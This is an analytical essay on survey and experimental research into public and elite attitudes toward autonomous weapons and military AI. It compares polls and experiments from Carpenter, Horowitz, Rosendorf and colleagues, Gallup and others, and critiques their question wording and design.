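In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) had the polling company YouGov ask Americans how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. YouGov first told respondents that humans controlled existing drones, whereas the new weapons could make targeting and firing decisions on their own. 26% were in favor, 55% were opposed and 18% were not sure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 39% of the sample strongly opposed and 10% strongly in favor. In a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to kill, and 19% opposed it.

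When Carpenter asked respondents to explain their answers, many who had chosen "not sure" turned out to lean against the weapons, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Supporters most often mentioned protecting American troops, the same reason many Americans gave for bombing an Iranian city. Few supporters mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody thought autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, as Good Authority reports.

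Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other Americans, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. If soldiers don't want this protection, the case for offering it looks weaker. But only about one in 200 American adults is on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would have included about five active-duty troops. The result for the wider group of veterans and military families is more believable.

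### Horowitz's experiment

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested whether this opposition would weaken once people heard what the weapons were for. He asked a question similar to Carpenter's of a convenience sample of Americans, who were easy to recruit rather than randomly selected. Among those given no extra context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

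Other respondents first read something that made the weapons seem more or less necessary, such as that they would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz explains that support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. It also rose when people learned that other countries were developing them. In a later lecture, covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz went further, saying that people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are developing and deploying the technology.

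Carpenter read the same data differently. Writing on Duck of Minerva, she pointed out that 50% of respondents still opposed the weapons after reading that they were both necessary and effective. This shows that not everyone's objections disappeared, but it can't be used to measure how much the favorable information changed opinion. Only 48% were opposed without that information, so comparing the two figures would suggest that it slightly increased opposition, which neither researcher believes. The figures probably come from questions with different wording or answer options.

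### Leading questions and the public conscience

Carpenter's main complaint was that Horowitz had led his respondents. She argued that a survey can produce almost any answer if it first gives people a reason for it, so their unprompted opinions are the best guide to the public conscience. She also called the experiment biased, because it included arguments for autonomous weapons but no version in which they malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Finally, she thought a conscience keeps people from pursuing their interests without limit, so one can't measure it by offering them a benefit and counting how many give in. She drew a comparison with polling on torture, which some Americans accept when a question assumes that it works, although a majority opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

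Horowitz replied that he had claimed only to test whether context changes opinion, not to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first reactions may be what the political scientist John Zaller calls non-attitudes, answers made up on the spot. In real life, politicians, officers and campaigners would supply the context. Horowitz also doubted that any question is neutral. Someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones in an unprompted survey, and the researcher will wrongly count this as an objection to autonomy.

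He defended the favorable prompts by pointing out that Carpenter had already found opposition. If even those prompts had failed to raise support, that would have been strong evidence that the public's view was firm. This is a sound way to test firmness, but it means the experiment could only show how far support might rise, not how far it might fall.

For predicting what a public would accept during a war, Horowitz's method is the better one, because a government that wanted to use autonomous weapons would certainly explain why. His experiment is a poor forecast of the outcome, because opponents would speak too. Carpenter and Montgomery's later experiment on Iran has the opposite weakness, because its prompts favored restraint. (By then Carpenter was evidently less opposed to prompting people.)

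The legal dispute is harder to settle with data. Carpenter thinks only moral beliefs should count as public conscience, while Horowitz notes that weighing costs and benefits can be moral reasoning. Rathbun and Stein made a similar point about nuclear weapons. Someone who changes their answer to support an autonomous weapon because it would kill fewer bystanders is still using their conscience.

### Objections to the machine and objections to its mistakes

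Newer research has tried to separate these motives. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of an attitude depends on two things: whether the person holds it as a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon's inherent character or the outcomes of using it. That gives four ways of reasoning, which these invented opponents illustrate:

- "A machine must never decide to kill a person." This is a moral conviction about the weapon itself, and no test result should change it.
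- "It's wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians than a soldier would." This is also a moral conviction, but it could turn into equally firm support if the machine proved more careful.
- "Robots with guns give me the creeps." This is a dislike of the weapon itself without a moral principle behind it, so it might fade with familiarity.
- "They probably don't work very well." This is a practical doubt about outcomes, and a successful demonstration could remove it.

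In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. So a majority against autonomous weapons could include many people who sincerely object on moral grounds but would still change their minds.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how easily people would drop their opposition to autonomous weapons. In June 2022 they recruited 999 Americans online, with quotas for gender and party. Respondents read about a UN-backed multinational force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone whose human pilot would choose the target or a drone whose computer would choose it. Both would keep the troops safe, but either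 might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents then chose which drone the commander should use.

Only 7% of people given no further information chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read figures from past operations comparing the risk of misidentifying civilians. Rosendorf and his colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. Odds are the share of people who choose something divided by the share who don't, so 7% gives odds of 7 ÷ 93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by the first ratio, 2.011, gives odds of 0.151, which convert back to a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or about 13%. The same calculation gives the other shares in this table.

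| What the group read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | | 7% |
| The two drones are equally risky | 2.01 | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | 10.24 | about 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 1.24 | about 66% |

The 48-point jump from 13% to 61% is very large for this research. Increasing the number of American lives at stake from 100 to 40,000 raised support for a nuclear strike on Iran by less than 30 points. The last change in the table is small enough that it could be due to chance.

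In the second row, about 87% of people who learned that the two drones were equally risky still chose the one with a human pilot. If they had objected to autonomous drones only because they feared mistakes, about half should have chosen each. A separate group of 300 Americans, asked to guess the risks, put the chance of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Some people in the experiment may not have believed that the risks were equal, but many evidently wanted a person to decide even when it made no difference to civilians.

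Nearly everyone preferred a human pilot to a machine when the risks were equal, but more than half of them switched to the machine for a modest reduction in the risk to civilians. Around a third kept the human pilot even when the machine was much safer. This third should include the people who think a machine must never decide to kill, along with an unknown number who doubted that the machine was safer.

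The design probably made opinion look more flexible than it is. Respondents had to choose one of two drones and couldn't call off the strike. Apart from the pilot, the only difference they read about was the risk to civilians, so even a slight concern for civilians could decide their choice. The 61% preferred an autonomous drone to a more dangerous piloted one, which is a much weaker commitment than wanting their country to use autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* concludes that if autonomous weapons become better than humans at recognizing targets, "the public will support them". A safer conclusion is that one common reason for opposing them would lose its force.

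People would also have to believe that the technology had improved. One respondent in 2022 didn't think AI was advanced enough "yet". AI has advanced a great deal since then, but Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that Americans trusted it no more than a year earlier, even though they were using it much more.

### Responsibility and dignity

Critics of autonomous weapons also warn of a responsibility gap. If a machine kills the wrong people, it can't stand trial, and it may be unfair to punish a commander who could not have foreseen the error. In the same experiment, one group read that the drones were equally risky and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but this assurance made no significant difference. Yet in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for deaths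 caused by an autonomous drone. Participants in the experiment may have doubted the assurance, but it seems more likely that they saw the problem and didn't let it decide their choice, because people who saw a gap were no less willing to choose the autonomous drone.

Dignity is the most abstract of the three concerns. Some philosophers hold that killing by algorithm treats a person as a data point, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life. Making the weapon more accurate would not answer this objection. A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and his colleagues asked 836 of the participants about dignity. Those who expressed more concern for it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone.

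This correlation is not very informative, because one of the three items in the dignity score was agreement that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans".

That comes close to asking people whether they oppose autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the two drones in terms of human dignity, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that if a drone kills people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Many people seem to share that intuition without connecting it to philosophers' idea of dignity.

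These results also bear on the dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites earlier polls in which 66% of opponents agreed that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, 53% agreed that they would be unaccountable, and only 42% worried about technical failures. Information about errors nevertheless changed far more answers than the assurance about accountability did. The reasons people give for a view therefore don't reliably predict what would change it, which favors Horowitz's approach. But an error in this scenario meant killing a civilian, so people who responded to the risk may have been acting on a moral conviction.

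### The same test in four countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American, and the scenarios often involve terrorists, whom respondents may be happy to see killed by any means. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some respondents read about a fight against terrorists and others about one against an aggressor state. The experiment also varied what they read about the danger of hitting the wrong people.

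Information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that hatred of terrorists had inflated the earlier American results.

The missing effect makes sense because respondents in the Nigerian scenario were choosing only between two ways of attacking the same enemy, so hostility gave them no reason to prefer the autonomous weapon. Americans were more willing to kill Afghan villagers who supported the Taliban, but in that experiment respondents were deciding how many people would die.

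Support in the experiment was highest in China. In a 2018 Ipsos poll on using autonomous weapons in war, however, only 32% of Chinese respondents were in favor, compared with 36% of Brazilians and 24% of Americans (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*). India had the highest support among the countries the Ipsos report details, at 50%. Chinese opinion may have changed, but the rankings could also differ because the poll asked about the weapons in general and the experiment described a particular use.

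### Does protecting soldiers justify autonomy?

In the Nigerian scenario, the piloted drone kept troops as safe as the autonomous one did. Among people who read no risk figures, 93% chose the piloted drone, which kept a human in charge. Concern for soldiers can lead people to favor machines over troops, as the drone experiments showed, but that concern alone doesn't give them a reason to let a machine choose the targets.

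Protecting soldiers would be a reason to support autonomous weapons if remote control stopped working, for example because the enemy jammed every radio link. A commander could then send only soldiers or autonomous drones, so the number of soldiers' lives at stake would matter again. Horowitz's finding that support rises when the weapons protect American troops would be more relevant here. We can learn little about this case from the Nigerian experiment, because its respondents could always keep a human pilot in control without putting soldiers at risk.

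A useful experiment would therefore vary the alternative to autonomous weapons. One group would choose between autonomous and piloted drones, and another between autonomous drones and infantry, with the same risk to civilians in both groups. If support for autonomous drones were much higher in the second group, we could attribute the difference to the protection of soldiers. The experiment could also vary how many soldiers would die, since the number mattered in the Iran and Afghanistan experiments. We know that protecting soldiers raises support for autonomous weapons, but without such a test we don't know how much of that support would remain if a remotely piloted weapon could do the same job.

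Support for autonomous weapons also seems to rise when national security is at stake. In the American surveys of 2018 and 2020 described in *Adopting AI* (2023), average support was 2.03 overall and 2.31 when the question concerned a situation of high importance to national security. The 0.28-point difference may reflect fear for the country, concern for its soldiers or a belief that important missions justify more, but it doesn't show which of these mattered.

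### When other countries build them first

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults from April 25 to May 5, 2025, with the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries and 48% opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had developed these weapons first, 53% supported developing them and 32% opposed it. Strong support rose 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

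Vigers and Lall don't mention a random split, so Gallup may well have asked the same people both questions. In that case, the 14-point rise is not a treatment effect in the usual sense. People who have just opposed the weapons and are then asked about other nations developing them first can easily guess that the new fact is supposed to matter. Some will change their answer for that reason, while others will keep theirs to seem consistent. Random assignment would have avoided both pressures by showing each group only one version.

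Asking the same people twice has the advantage of revealing individual changes of mind. If Gallup did this, at least 14% of Americans switched to supporting the weapons. Most of the 53% would then have supported them anyway, unless large numbers switched the other way. Vigers and Lall describe support as conditional on other nations going first, but for a large part of the public it evidently isn't. Almost a third of Americans still opposed developing the weapons.

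Better evidence that foreign development matters comes from an experiment in *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans. Respondents supported autonomous weapons more when told that rivals were already developing them, and also when told that allies were. The study interprets its results as evidence that security concerns can override people's opposition to a taboo weapon.

That interpretation is incomplete because support also rises when allies develop the weapons. Americans who hear that Britain is developing autonomous weapons have little reason to feel less safe, but they may conclude that the weapons must work, that respectable countries consider them acceptable, or that the technology is coming whatever America does. Any of these beliefs could also explain part of the response to rivals. To isolate the effect of threat, researchers would need to measure how much more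 support rises when a rival develops the weapons than when an ally does.

Foreign competition didn't change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. At first sight, it seems inconsistent to want more weapons and be no less keen on limiting them. A simple example shows why it needn't be. Suppose someone rates four possible situations out of 10:

| Who has autonomous weapons | Rating |
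|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Only their own country | 7 |
| Both their country and its rival | 4 |
| Only the rival | 0 |

While the rival has no autonomous weapons, this person opposes building them, because doing so would lower the rating from 10 to 7. Once the rival has them, building them would raise the rating from 0 to 4, so the person supports it. The person also wants a treaty that removes the weapons from both sides, because that would raise the rating from 4 to 10. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too.

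Someone with these ratings truly prefers a world without autonomous weapons but would still answer Gallup's two questions in opposite ways, so the switch doesn't prove that the first answer was shallow. Still, a government could overcome such people's opposition by persuading them that a rival had gone first, whether or not this was true. They would keep supporting a treaty only if they trusted the other side to comply.

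### Building a weapon is not the same as using it

Gallup asked about developing autonomous weapons, whereas Carpenter had asked about using them in war. People could favor the first and oppose the second, for instance because they want to understand the technology or to deter an enemy. The main American polls differ in roughly the way one would expect if many people make this distinction:

| Poll of Americans | Question | Support | Oppose |
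|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Using them in war | 26% | 55% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | Using them in war | 24% | 52% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Developing them | 39% | 48% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Developing them if other nations do so first | 53% | 32% |

Support was 13 to 15 points higher for development than for use, a gap about as large as the shift Gallup found when it mentioned other nations. Opinion could have changed between 2018 and 2025, so the table alone doesn't show that the wording caused the difference. A poll by ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, is more direct evidence because it offered both options in one question. It found that 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, 49% wanted the country to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research.

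Most Americans who accept work on these weapons therefore seem not to support deploying them. The 53% in Gallup's survey is a poor estimate of how many would approve if a commander sent an autonomous weapon into battle. The 61% who chose the safer autonomous drone in the Nigerian experiment is no better an estimate, because those respondents had to pick one of two drones. The 14-point rise in the first survey and the 48-point jump in the second also don't show that civilians matter more to Americans than foreign rivals do, because the surveys measured different outcomes and only the second comparison was certainly randomized. The results do suggest that accuracy could very quickly change which weapon people prefer once their country has decided to attack.

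A rival may be developing autonomous weapons, have them ready to use, or already be killing people with them. Gallup and the 2025 study covered only the first case, which is the mildest. An enemy that used autonomous weapons against American troops would give the public new reasons to reply in kind, including fear of losing and a desire for revenge. Revenge was the main reason the British gave in 1941 for wanting to bomb German civilians. Polls about a rival's research program can't measure that motive, so they may well understate how much support would rise in a war.

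## Which military uses of AI does the public want humans to control?

Autonomous weapons are a small part of what armed forces do with AI. Armed forces also use it to read satellite photographs, plan routes and suggest targets, and someone who objects to a machine that kills on its own may not object to these other uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, only one of which was an autonomous weapon.

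The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated all six uses, so the survey was not an experiment.

### Six uses of AI

The researchers classified the uses by whether they are lethal and by how much the AI does. The AI can supply information for later decisions (decision support), recommend actions to people during an operation ("human in the loop"), or act by itself. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

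| What the AI does | Place in the grid | Average of the nine countries | United States | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | 5.22 | 5.04 to 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | 5.15 | 4.94 to 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | 4.99 | 4.71 to 5.52 |
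| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.67 to 5.41 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | 4.83 | 4.45 to 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | 4.31 | 3.89 to 5.06 |

People in every country rated fully autonomous lethal force lowest. On average, it scored about 0.4 points below the next lowest use, AI that suggests attack options. No other neighboring uses in the ranking differ by more than 0.13 points. But people rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes almost as highly as AI that recommends evacuation routes, and slightly higher in Spain and Taiwan.

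*Beyond Killer Robots* gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the correct midpoint is 4. The paper also reports that the autonomous lethal system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it scored 3.89, which is true only if the midpoint is 4. The main conclusion holds with the correct midpoint, since the average in the other eight countries was still on the accepting side. The British score has a margin of error of about 0.14, so it is hard to distinguish from an even balance, and Germany's 4.15 is only just above the midpoint.

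These averages probably slightly overstate public acceptance, because they leave out people who gave no rating. The share who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating at all.

The description of the autonomous weapon was also mild. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which could suggest a battery that shoots down incoming missiles. The description did not mention civilians or the risk of hitting the wrong people. A drone that searches a town for fighters would surely have scored lower. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a defensive system, and they expect moral objections to matter more for an offensive one.

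Respondents never saw the grid, and only the last description mentioned human involvement. The others did not say that a person would choose among the attack options or that nobody would supervise the jamming drones. The survey therefore shows that people react when a description rules out human intervention in killing. It is much weaker evidence about smaller reductions in human control, because respondents may have imagined a human in charge of all the other uses.

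### Who supports military AI?

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI as a kind of AI, as a killer robot or as a kind of military power. They measured each outlook with statements that respondents rated from 1 to 7:

- Perceived benefits of AI, for example that it will drive economic growth or help governments manage crises.
- Principled opposition to lethal autonomy, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.
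- Hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, for example that war is sometimes necessary to protect one's country's interests.

They also measured perceived risks of AI, such as unemployment and loss of control. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated military AI for each extra point on a scale, compared with people of similar age, gender and education who scored similarly on the other scales.

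| One more point on | All six uses | Three non-lethal uses | Three lethal uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | +0.45 | +0.41 | +0.49 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Perceived risks of AI | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.15 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

Perceived benefits had by far the strongest link with support. Someone who rated AI's benefits at 6 would rate the six uses about 1.8 points higher, on average, than an otherwise similar person who rated the benefits at 2 (4 × 0.45).

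Across all six uses, the link for principled opposition (−0.01) is indistinguishable from zero, because a small positive link for the three uses that don't involve killing mostly cancels the negative one for lethal uses. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that moral objections are irrelevant. For the autonomous lethal system alone, the link was clearly negative. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, which makes it a little less secure, though the margin of error is only about 0.03.

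Even −0.13 is a weak link, since moving from complete rejection of the moral principle to complete agreement, a rise of 6 points, would lower the rating by only about 0.8. Americans' average agreement that machines should "never" make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet they gave a machine that makes such decisions on its own an average rating of 4.31. Some may have pictured it destroying missiles or vehicles rather than people. Others probably endorsed the principle without applying it, like the Americans in Carpenter and Montgomery's survey who called attacks on civilians wrong and then chose to bomb a city.

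*Beyond Killer Robots* suggests that experience with "smart toasters" may shape opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. The survey doesn't show this, because it measured beliefs about AI's benefits, not experience with AI. Two of its four statements were about governments managing crises and humanity surviving existential threats, so it isn't surprising that people who expect AI to help with those also want the army to have it. Support for military AI could also make people more optimistic about AI in general.

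Using AI more doesn't seem to make people like it more. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% less than a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

In the nine-country survey, respondents about 16 years older gave ratings about 0.13 points higher on average. The American poll found a much wider age gap on AI that selects military targets. Generation Z opposed it by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%.

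Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive.

### Why would people who fear AI support its military use?

The researchers found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suggest that people who consider AI dangerous may also consider it powerful, and so want their own side to have it before an enemy does. Other respondents may know more about AI and see both its benefits and its risks.

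The arms-race explanation fits the earlier finding that Americans support autonomous weapons more when they hear that rivals are developing them. But this explanation should apply much less to evacuation routes than to attacks, and the link was almost as strong for non-lethal uses as for lethal ones. The link was somewhat stronger for the autonomous weapon, perhaps only because people's ratings of that weapon varied more.

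Another possible explanation is that some people tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. All the statements about risks ran in one direction, as did the ratings of military AI, so this habit alone would create a positive link between them. There are signs of this in the data. The average respondent in Taiwan agreed both that military force is "never justified" (5.48) and that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). Confidence in the international order was also positively linked to support (0.10), although the researchers had expected it to reduce support.

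Ipsos removed some respondents who gave the same answer all the way down a list, but that would not catch a milder form of the habit. If the milder form was common, it probably pushed that link upwards too, making principled opposition look less important than it is.

The comparison also holds perceived benefits constant. Among people who see the same benefits in AI, those who see more risk are slightly more supportive. But people who worry about AI often see fewer benefits in it, so as a group they may still be less supportive than everyone else.

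### What Americans mean by a human decision

Several American polls asked more directly about human control in February and March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 42% of registered voters thought an AI company should decide how the military may use its technology, while 17% thought the military should be able to use it regardless.

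The think tank ITIF commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on February 25. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. Only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, but 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them.

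The last two figures are consistent, because the statement that 71% agreed with left open whether the country would ever deploy the weapons. The 49% who chose research without deployment and the 21% who wanted both add up to 70%, close to the 71%. Among Republicans, 44% chose research only and 35% chose deployment, which add up to the 79% who agreed with the statement about research. People seem to have understood the difference between studying a weapon and using it.

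They may have been less clear about what an "AI-controlled weapon" is. Among Republicans, 81% wanted a human always to make the final decision and 35% wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, so at least 16% wanted both (81 + 35 − 100). These respondents presumably imagined AI-controlled weapons that would wait for a person's approval.

Morning Consult also polled 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates on technology policy. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 72% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system could take a life, and 13% opposed it. Asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed" to choose when to kill someone in war "without a human making the final decision", 29% agreed and 57% disagreed.

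More than twice as many people therefore seemed to accept machines that kill on their own as said they opposed a rule against them. Some may have wanted a general rule with rare exceptions, since the question included the word "ever". But much of the mismatch probably came from the answer options, which ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" even though the question was yes-or-no. Someone who chose "strongly agree" might have meant that a human should make the final decision, since the question nearly ended with those words. The 29% is probably too high, and the question about required approval is a better guide.

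The group's most quoted result has a different weakness. The press release *New Poll* (Rocco 2026) leads with the 75% who agreed that decisions about lethal force should "involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems", and leaves out the 29%. Almost anyone could agree with that statement. Even someone who wants AI to make nearly all the decisions, with a general checking occasionally, doesn't want to leave them "entirely" to AI.

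### Would a better machine change their minds?

None of these American questions about lethal force described a benefit of giving up human control. In the Nigerian scenario that Rosendorf and his colleagues tested, most people switched to an autonomous drone once they read that it was less likely to hit civilians. In the ITIF poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death military decisions without human oversight. If many of the 79% who wanted a human to decide did so because they thought AI was not yet reliable enough, some could change their minds as AI improves.

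But people in the Nigerian scenario had to choose between the more accurate machine and a human decision. Americans strongly prefer to have both when they can. In March, Quinnipiac University asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 81% wanted a combination of the two, 14% only a human and 3% only the AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* also finds people fairly comfortable with a role for AI as long as it doesn't make the final decision.

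Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that could measure this preference. They planned to randomly assign about 1,500 American adults to read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, acting either alone or under human oversight. Respondents would first say whether they would accept the AI if it did no better than humans. They would then read about improvements in performance, equal treatment (civilian protection, for weapons) or cost, rising from 1% to 100%. The smallest improvement at which someone accepts the AI is the improvement they demand, though some people will refuse at every level.

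Suppose the typical respondent accepted a supervised weapon if it was 5% better than a human, but an unsupervised one only if it was 30% better. They would then require an extra 25 percentage points of performance to give up human oversight. The share who always refuse would show more directly than the earlier experiments how many people hold an absolute rule. However, offering people larger and larger improvements may suggest that they should eventually accept the weapon.

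The experiment also includes a real donation to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Participants can raise or cancel the donation at a personal cost of at most 75 cents, and only one participant's choice will count. The researchers scheduled the survey for the second half of May 2026. A search by title in December found no results.

### When human approval is a formality

Public opinion is less clear on AI that suggests targets for a person to approve. In March, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it. In the nine-country survey, Americans gave AI that identifies targets an average rating of 4.85 out of 7, well on the accepting side of the scale. One survey used telephone interviews and the other an online panel, which may explain some of the difference. The wording probably matters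 too, because "selects" suggests that the machine makes the decision, while "identifies potential targets" suggests that somebody else does.

Having an officer check each target can make little difference in practice. Suppose an AI system suggests 300 targets during a ten-hour shift and 10% of them are mistakes. If the officer has the time and information to catch 80% of the mistakes, 6 of the 30 will lead to a strike. But the officer has only two minutes for each target. If the officer catches only 10% of the mistakes, the army will strike 27 wrong targets, compared with 30 if nobody had checked.

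Jungherr and colleagues cite research showing that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to step in. They also cite press reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time during its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Such systems are useful largely because they are fast, and careful checking slows them down, so a commander in a hurry has a strong reason to let the checks become a formality.

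A government could therefore satisfy most respondents in these polls without giving anyone much control. An officer who approves each target after a few seconds meets the requirement that 72% of Americans supported, at least on paper. Nobody asked them how long the officer should have or what information the officer should see, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would object to a rushed approval. People who want a human to catch mistakes should object, but people who mainly want someone to hold responsible might not.

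A survey experiment could distinguish these motives by telling some respondents that the officer has twenty seconds for each target and others that the officer has twenty minutes. Equal support in both groups would mean that respondents care more about having a human present than about what the human can do.

Americans also don't seem to find human control especially reassuring in itself. In a later poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A rule that an officer must approve every strike addresses only the smaller group's concern, because it would not stop an officer who wants to hit the wrong target.

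## Are leaders and officers more restrained than the public?

Most of the experiments so far have surveyed voters, but leaders and officers are the ones who approve targets and launch missiles. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. If leaders and officers object to nuclear weapons more firmly than the public does, it matters less that about half of Americans would accept a nuclear strike to save their soldiers. But leaders and officers may not be more restrained. In June 1945, when 54% of Americans still opposed using poison gas against Japan, the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, wanted to use it.

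### How researchers study elites

Political scientists call a difference between the views of decision-makers and ordinary citizens an elite–public gap. To measure it, they survey legislators, officers and officials, run war games with them, or search archives for records of earlier games and decisions. In a war game, players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis and respond to each other's moves, so a reckless choice can hurt them later in the game, unlike a reckless answer on a questionnaire.

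Powerful people are hard to survey. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), one of the main studies, surveyed 117 British members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. That is about 18% of the House of Commons, a large sample for this kind of research. But if the study had compared support for some action between two groups of these MPs, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 18 percentage points, and it could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points.

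They instead showed every MP both versions of their scenario and compared each MP's answers. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier draft of the study, cites research in which this design cut standard errors by 20% to 58%. However, respondents can see which detail has changed and may guess what the researchers expect, although the same research found this worry overstated.

Elites' guarded answers are harder to correct for. An MP who endorses a nuclear strike in a survey may worry that the answer will leak, while a voter answering online has nothing to lose. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, expects people in armed forces to be especially inclined to give acceptable answers, since commanders set the culture there. Some of the restraint elites show in surveys may therefore be caution about what they tell a researcher.

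"Elite" is also a loose term that covers war college students, civil servants and backbench MPs, few of whom will ever decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

### Do elites react differently?

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis of 162 paired experiments from across politics, each pair testing the same treatment on ordinary citizens and on some kind of political elite. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, over 98% of the treatment effects did not differ in sign between the two groups, and almost 90% did not differ in size. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, put the exact count of statistically significant differences at 19 of 162 (11.7%) after correcting for multiple comparisons, and found that this result survived many robustness tests.

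However, a difference can be large without being significant if the elite sample is small. With 117 legislators and 1,000 citizens, a treatment's effects on the two groups would have to differ by about 19 points to be significant, and Kertzer's correction raises that threshold. The meta-analysis is good evidence that elites and citizens usually react in the same direction, but weaker evidence that they react equally strongly.

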